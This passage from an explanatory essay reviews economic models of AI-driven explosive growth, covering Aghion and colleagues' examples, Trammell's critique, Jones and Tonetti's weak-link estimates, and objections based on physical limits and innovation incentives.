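where n = σ/(1−φ) and m = β/(1−α). The product m·n is γ, which the proof calls the loop gain. Combining the two equations to eliminate k shows that, once a is large, ȧ is at least proportional to a raised to the power

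m(n+1) / (m+1)

This equation has the same form as the one in the second example, where A became infinite at a finite date because the exponent was greater than one. Here the exponent is greater than one exactly when m·n is. With 80% automation and φ = −2, m is 4 and n is 1/3, so γ is 4/3 and the exponent is 16/15. With 75% automation, γ and the exponent are both exactly one. Wear on machines subtracts a term proportional to k. This can delay the explosion but not prevent it, because c₁·a^n eventually outgrows that term.

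### A machine that improves itself

In the first three examples, any superintelligence is a by-product of automation. Many futurists instead expect an AI to make itself vastly more intelligent first and then transform the economy. Aghion and colleagues modeled this in their fourth example by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows the equation Ȧ = A^(1+φ) and becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero.

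Output need not explode even if AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks, because physical tasks are also essential. Suppose that half of all tasks are physical, people do them as productively as before, and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive tasks is one half. Infinite productivity at cognitive tasks would then double output, or quadruple it if everyone who had done cognitive work moved to physical tasks. For output to explode, the AI would also have to speed up progress at physical tasks, for instance by inventing better robots and materials. Aghion and colleagues wrote down an equation in which AI speeds up this progress without limit, so both kinds of productivity explode together. Because the equation assumes this unlimited speedup, which is the point in dispute, it shows only what a superintelligence would need to do to make output explode.

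### Full automation of goods and research

Trammell mainly criticized this part of the chapter for playing down its most radical implication. In the third example, if machines can do every task in both goods production and research, a Type II explosion always follows, however quickly ideas become harder to find. As α approaches one, 1−α approaches zero and γ grows without bound, whatever the value of φ. Trammell thought Aghion and colleagues could have led with this result, and complained that they had "not even quite stated" it.

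This is because machines that can do everything can also build more machines. If they do so faster than they wear out, their number grows exponentially even without new technology. Exponential growth in the number of machine researchers is eventually enough to overcome any constant φ, and each improvement they find makes the machines multiply faster. The result does not depend on Cobb-Douglas production either, because with no tasks left for people, it no longer matters how well machines in one task can make up for a shortage of people in another.

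Trammell also found the four examples unsystematic, and he objected that the chapter ends with the obstacles to explosive growth. He suspected that Aghion and colleagues had held back because economists might react badly to models in which machines replace workers, having seen many such predictions fail. But he pointed out that Francois, in his comment on the chapter, had readily accepted that general AI might come soon.

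## Objections to explosive growth, and how later research has tested them

### Tasks that machines may never do

Aghion and colleagues raised four objections to their own explosive scenarios. The most obvious is that AI may never learn to do everything, and the tasks it can't do would then be weak links that keep output finite. The chapter contains no estimate of how much this matters in practice. Jones and Tonetti have since tried to measure it for the United States. They marked their March 2026 draft "the numbers may change" and revised the study several times that year, up to an NBER working paper published on 23 November.

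In that draft they began with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor can't explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. To find out what automation contributed, they needed the automated share of tasks over time, which no statistical office records, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated by various dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

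With an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at this pace makes labor about 2.4% more effective each year. The measured increase was 2.3%, so this concentration explains all of it, without people getting better at individual tasks or any other kind of progress. The effectiveness of capital fell by 1% a year, as expected if firms were spreading their machines over more tasks. Almost all productivity growth must then have come from better machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Machines accounted for about 35% of costs, and 35% of 3.6 is roughly the observed productivity growth.

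Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines. The same third of tasks would have kept getting cheaper, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

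That figure is not robust. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at "essentially all" productivity growth, and they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much.

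The same low elasticity implies small gains from perfecting only part of the economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1−s))^(3/7)

where the exponent comes from the elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. All cognitive work makes up about a third, by Jones and Tonetti's rough assumption, and perfecting it would add just under a fifth. Even infinite productivity at 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6 times. These are one-time gains that leave out new ideas and the movement of cognitive workers into other jobs, so the real effect would probably be larger. The elasticity also matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti took 0.3 from a large review of estimates, but others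 lie between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.5, perfecting all cognitive work would add 50%.

### Three endings that look alike until 2100

Jones and Tonetti simulated a future economy in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. They considered three outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

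If machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business, growth explodes in the first of these cases. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If the human share only shrinks towards zero, growth slowly approaches 19% a year. Yet the three paths are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth is still only about 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In this simulation, whether some tasks will always need people determines the long-run outcome but hardly affects anyone now alive, and economists could not tell from growth statistics for decades which path the economy was on.

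Growth is much faster if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. It starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones called this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. His figures in the talk were somewhat higher, with growth reaching 13%.

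In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds one, much like the γ of the chapter's third example. Jones and Tonetti connected it to the data with an approximation:

feedback ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / growth of output

For private business, the feedback is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or almost exactly one. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about two. The historical economy is so close to the threshold that an automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would raise the feedback to one. The feedback was above one in the January draft and 0.95 in the fuller March calculation. The slow acceleration over the coming decades appears in both drafts and is the more robust result.

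*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, makes a different criticism. It dates the 13% growth to 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could have affected them much. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, human labor stops being the weak link, and a low elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks no longer slows growth. This follows from the model, but the arrival date is the blogger's forecast, and most of the disagreement depends on it.

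### Ideas that get harder to find

Automating all of research would not help for long if each new idea were much harder to find than the last. Aghion and colleagues gave two reasons why it might be. One is the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones had described, which comes from the limits of human minds and may not limit an AI that can absorb far more existing knowledge. The other is that the easy discoveries may run out. They compared research to fishing in a pond, where AI could replace the fishermen but would not add more fish.

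Davidson and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find within each field, but argue that progress in one field can make up for this in another. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to further improvements of 0.6% in software and 0.5% in computer chips, and that a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. In either field alone, progress would fade, because each round of improvement would be only 0.6 times as large as the last. But if both fields improve by 1%, the next round brings 1.1% in each, and the one after that 1.21%. Progress can therefore keep accelerating across the two fields, even though each has diminishing returns on its own.

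In the second feedback loop, better technology raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, produced a singularity within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and that automation in other sectors reaches only 5%.

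Complete automation of software research is a large assumption, although AI has advanced quickly in software. In his 2026 essay, Jones cites tests by the research organization METR, which measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. AI could complete tasks of about 11 minutes half of the time in June 2024, and tasks of about 12 hours by the middle of 2026. Completing half of such tasks is still well short of doing all the research.

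Davidson and colleagues also claim that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti get a similar result. Their simulations also make ideas harder to find, with the returns to past ideas (φ) at −2, and growth still explodes in the one with faster automation. The two teams mainly disagree about the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues start with one kind of research that no longer needs people, while Jones and Tonetti start with an economy in which people still do about a fifth of all tasks and gradually lose them.

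### Physical limits

Even if machines could do every task, they might not be able to do some of them much better. Aghion and colleagues pointed out that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the 1940s, while power plants have barely improved. A plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity can at most double its efficiency, however intelligent its designers are. If electricity is essential, it can limit growth even in an economy without workers.

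This limits how efficient each plant can be, but machines could still build more plants. In a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research, because machines could reproduce themselves.

How much growth increases depends on how quickly machines can produce output worth as much as they cost. If 20% of output is invested and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth of 10% a year without better technology requires every $100 of machines to produce $75 of output a year. Jones and Tonetti's starting figures for the United States imply about $40, and people now do much of the work that produces it. If the figure stayed at $40 after full automation, the economy would grow by only 3% a year unless people invested far more. Scarce energy, land or minerals could keep machines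 too expensive, relative to what they produce, for double-digit growth.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They are nonetheless very optimistic about AI's abilities, and agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers.

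In their view, explosive growth needs five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on personal services or scarce physical goods. There have to be customers for the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Cyberattacks using AI must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to make technology advance explosively by automating research.

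Trammell and Korinek's result suggests that the last requirement is too strict for the long run. It is more reasonable within 15 years, because machines that only copied themselves might not do so fast enough. The two conclusions are compatible, since Moll and Imas make no claims about 2080 or 2100, and Trammell and Korinek examine what follows once machines can do essentially all work, whenever that happens.

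Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about future income levels rather than growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, income rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. These figures show how extreme predictions of double-digit growth are, but they aren't evidence against them. Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Even if they win, their more interesting claim, which concerns 10% growth, will remain largely untested.

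### Innovation without a reward

The fourth objection concerns incentives. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues adapted the model of creative destruction to show how a very capable AI might reduce growth by making innovations obsolete too quickly. In such models, a firm pays for research because it expects to earn a profit until somebody brings out something better. If the profit is π a year, the interest rate is r and competitors replace the product at an average rate m, the innovation is worth

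π / (r + m)

Suppose a new product earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. If a better product replaces it after twenty years on average, the innovation is worth $100 million. If AI shortens that average to two years, the innovation is worth about $18 million, and a $50 million research project to develop it would no longer be profitable. Firms may then stop paying people to do research, and if the economy still needs those people to turn new technologies into usable products, growth slows or stops.

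But AI would probably also make research cheaper. If the project's cost fell from $50 million to $5 million, it would be profitable even with the shorter life. Governments and universities also pay for much research without expecting to profit from a monopoly. The objection is strongest where human research remains essential and expensive while everything around it speeds up. Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot test it, because in them the fraction of output that goes into research is fixed whatever the reward.

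### The authors' own forecasts

In his essay in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones describes two extreme futures for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI speeds up programming, then AI research and finally the design of robots, and growth might exceed 10% a year. In the other, AI is the latest in a series of great inventions that have kept American growth at about 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. He expects something in between, with growth possibly above 5% if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can cause very large losses.

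Anthropic first contacted Jones about his current job there when the essay was already in proof, so the offer could not have shaped its argument. Readers may want to keep the job in mind when reading his later forecasts.

Aghion and Simon Bunel have made an estimate for the nearer future, in reply to Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them, and arrived at no more than 0.66% over the ten years, as 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a popular Chinese account of the debate. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade. The tenfold difference shows how little can be settled with the available data. Neither figure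 is much help in judging whether growth could become explosive, because adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out the feedback from faster research.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. Economists on both sides of this disagreement draw on the chapter. Korinek and Suh, like Davidson and colleagues, took up its condition for explosive growth, while Jones and Tonetti built on the weak-link model of production. Jones and Tonetti also name Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among those who consider such an explosion possible. Jones's essay cites the chapter for the claim that growth can explode in theory if AI automates most tasks, which in the chapter's third example requires an elasticity of exactly one, and again a few pages later for the weak-link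 case, in which the elasticity is below one.
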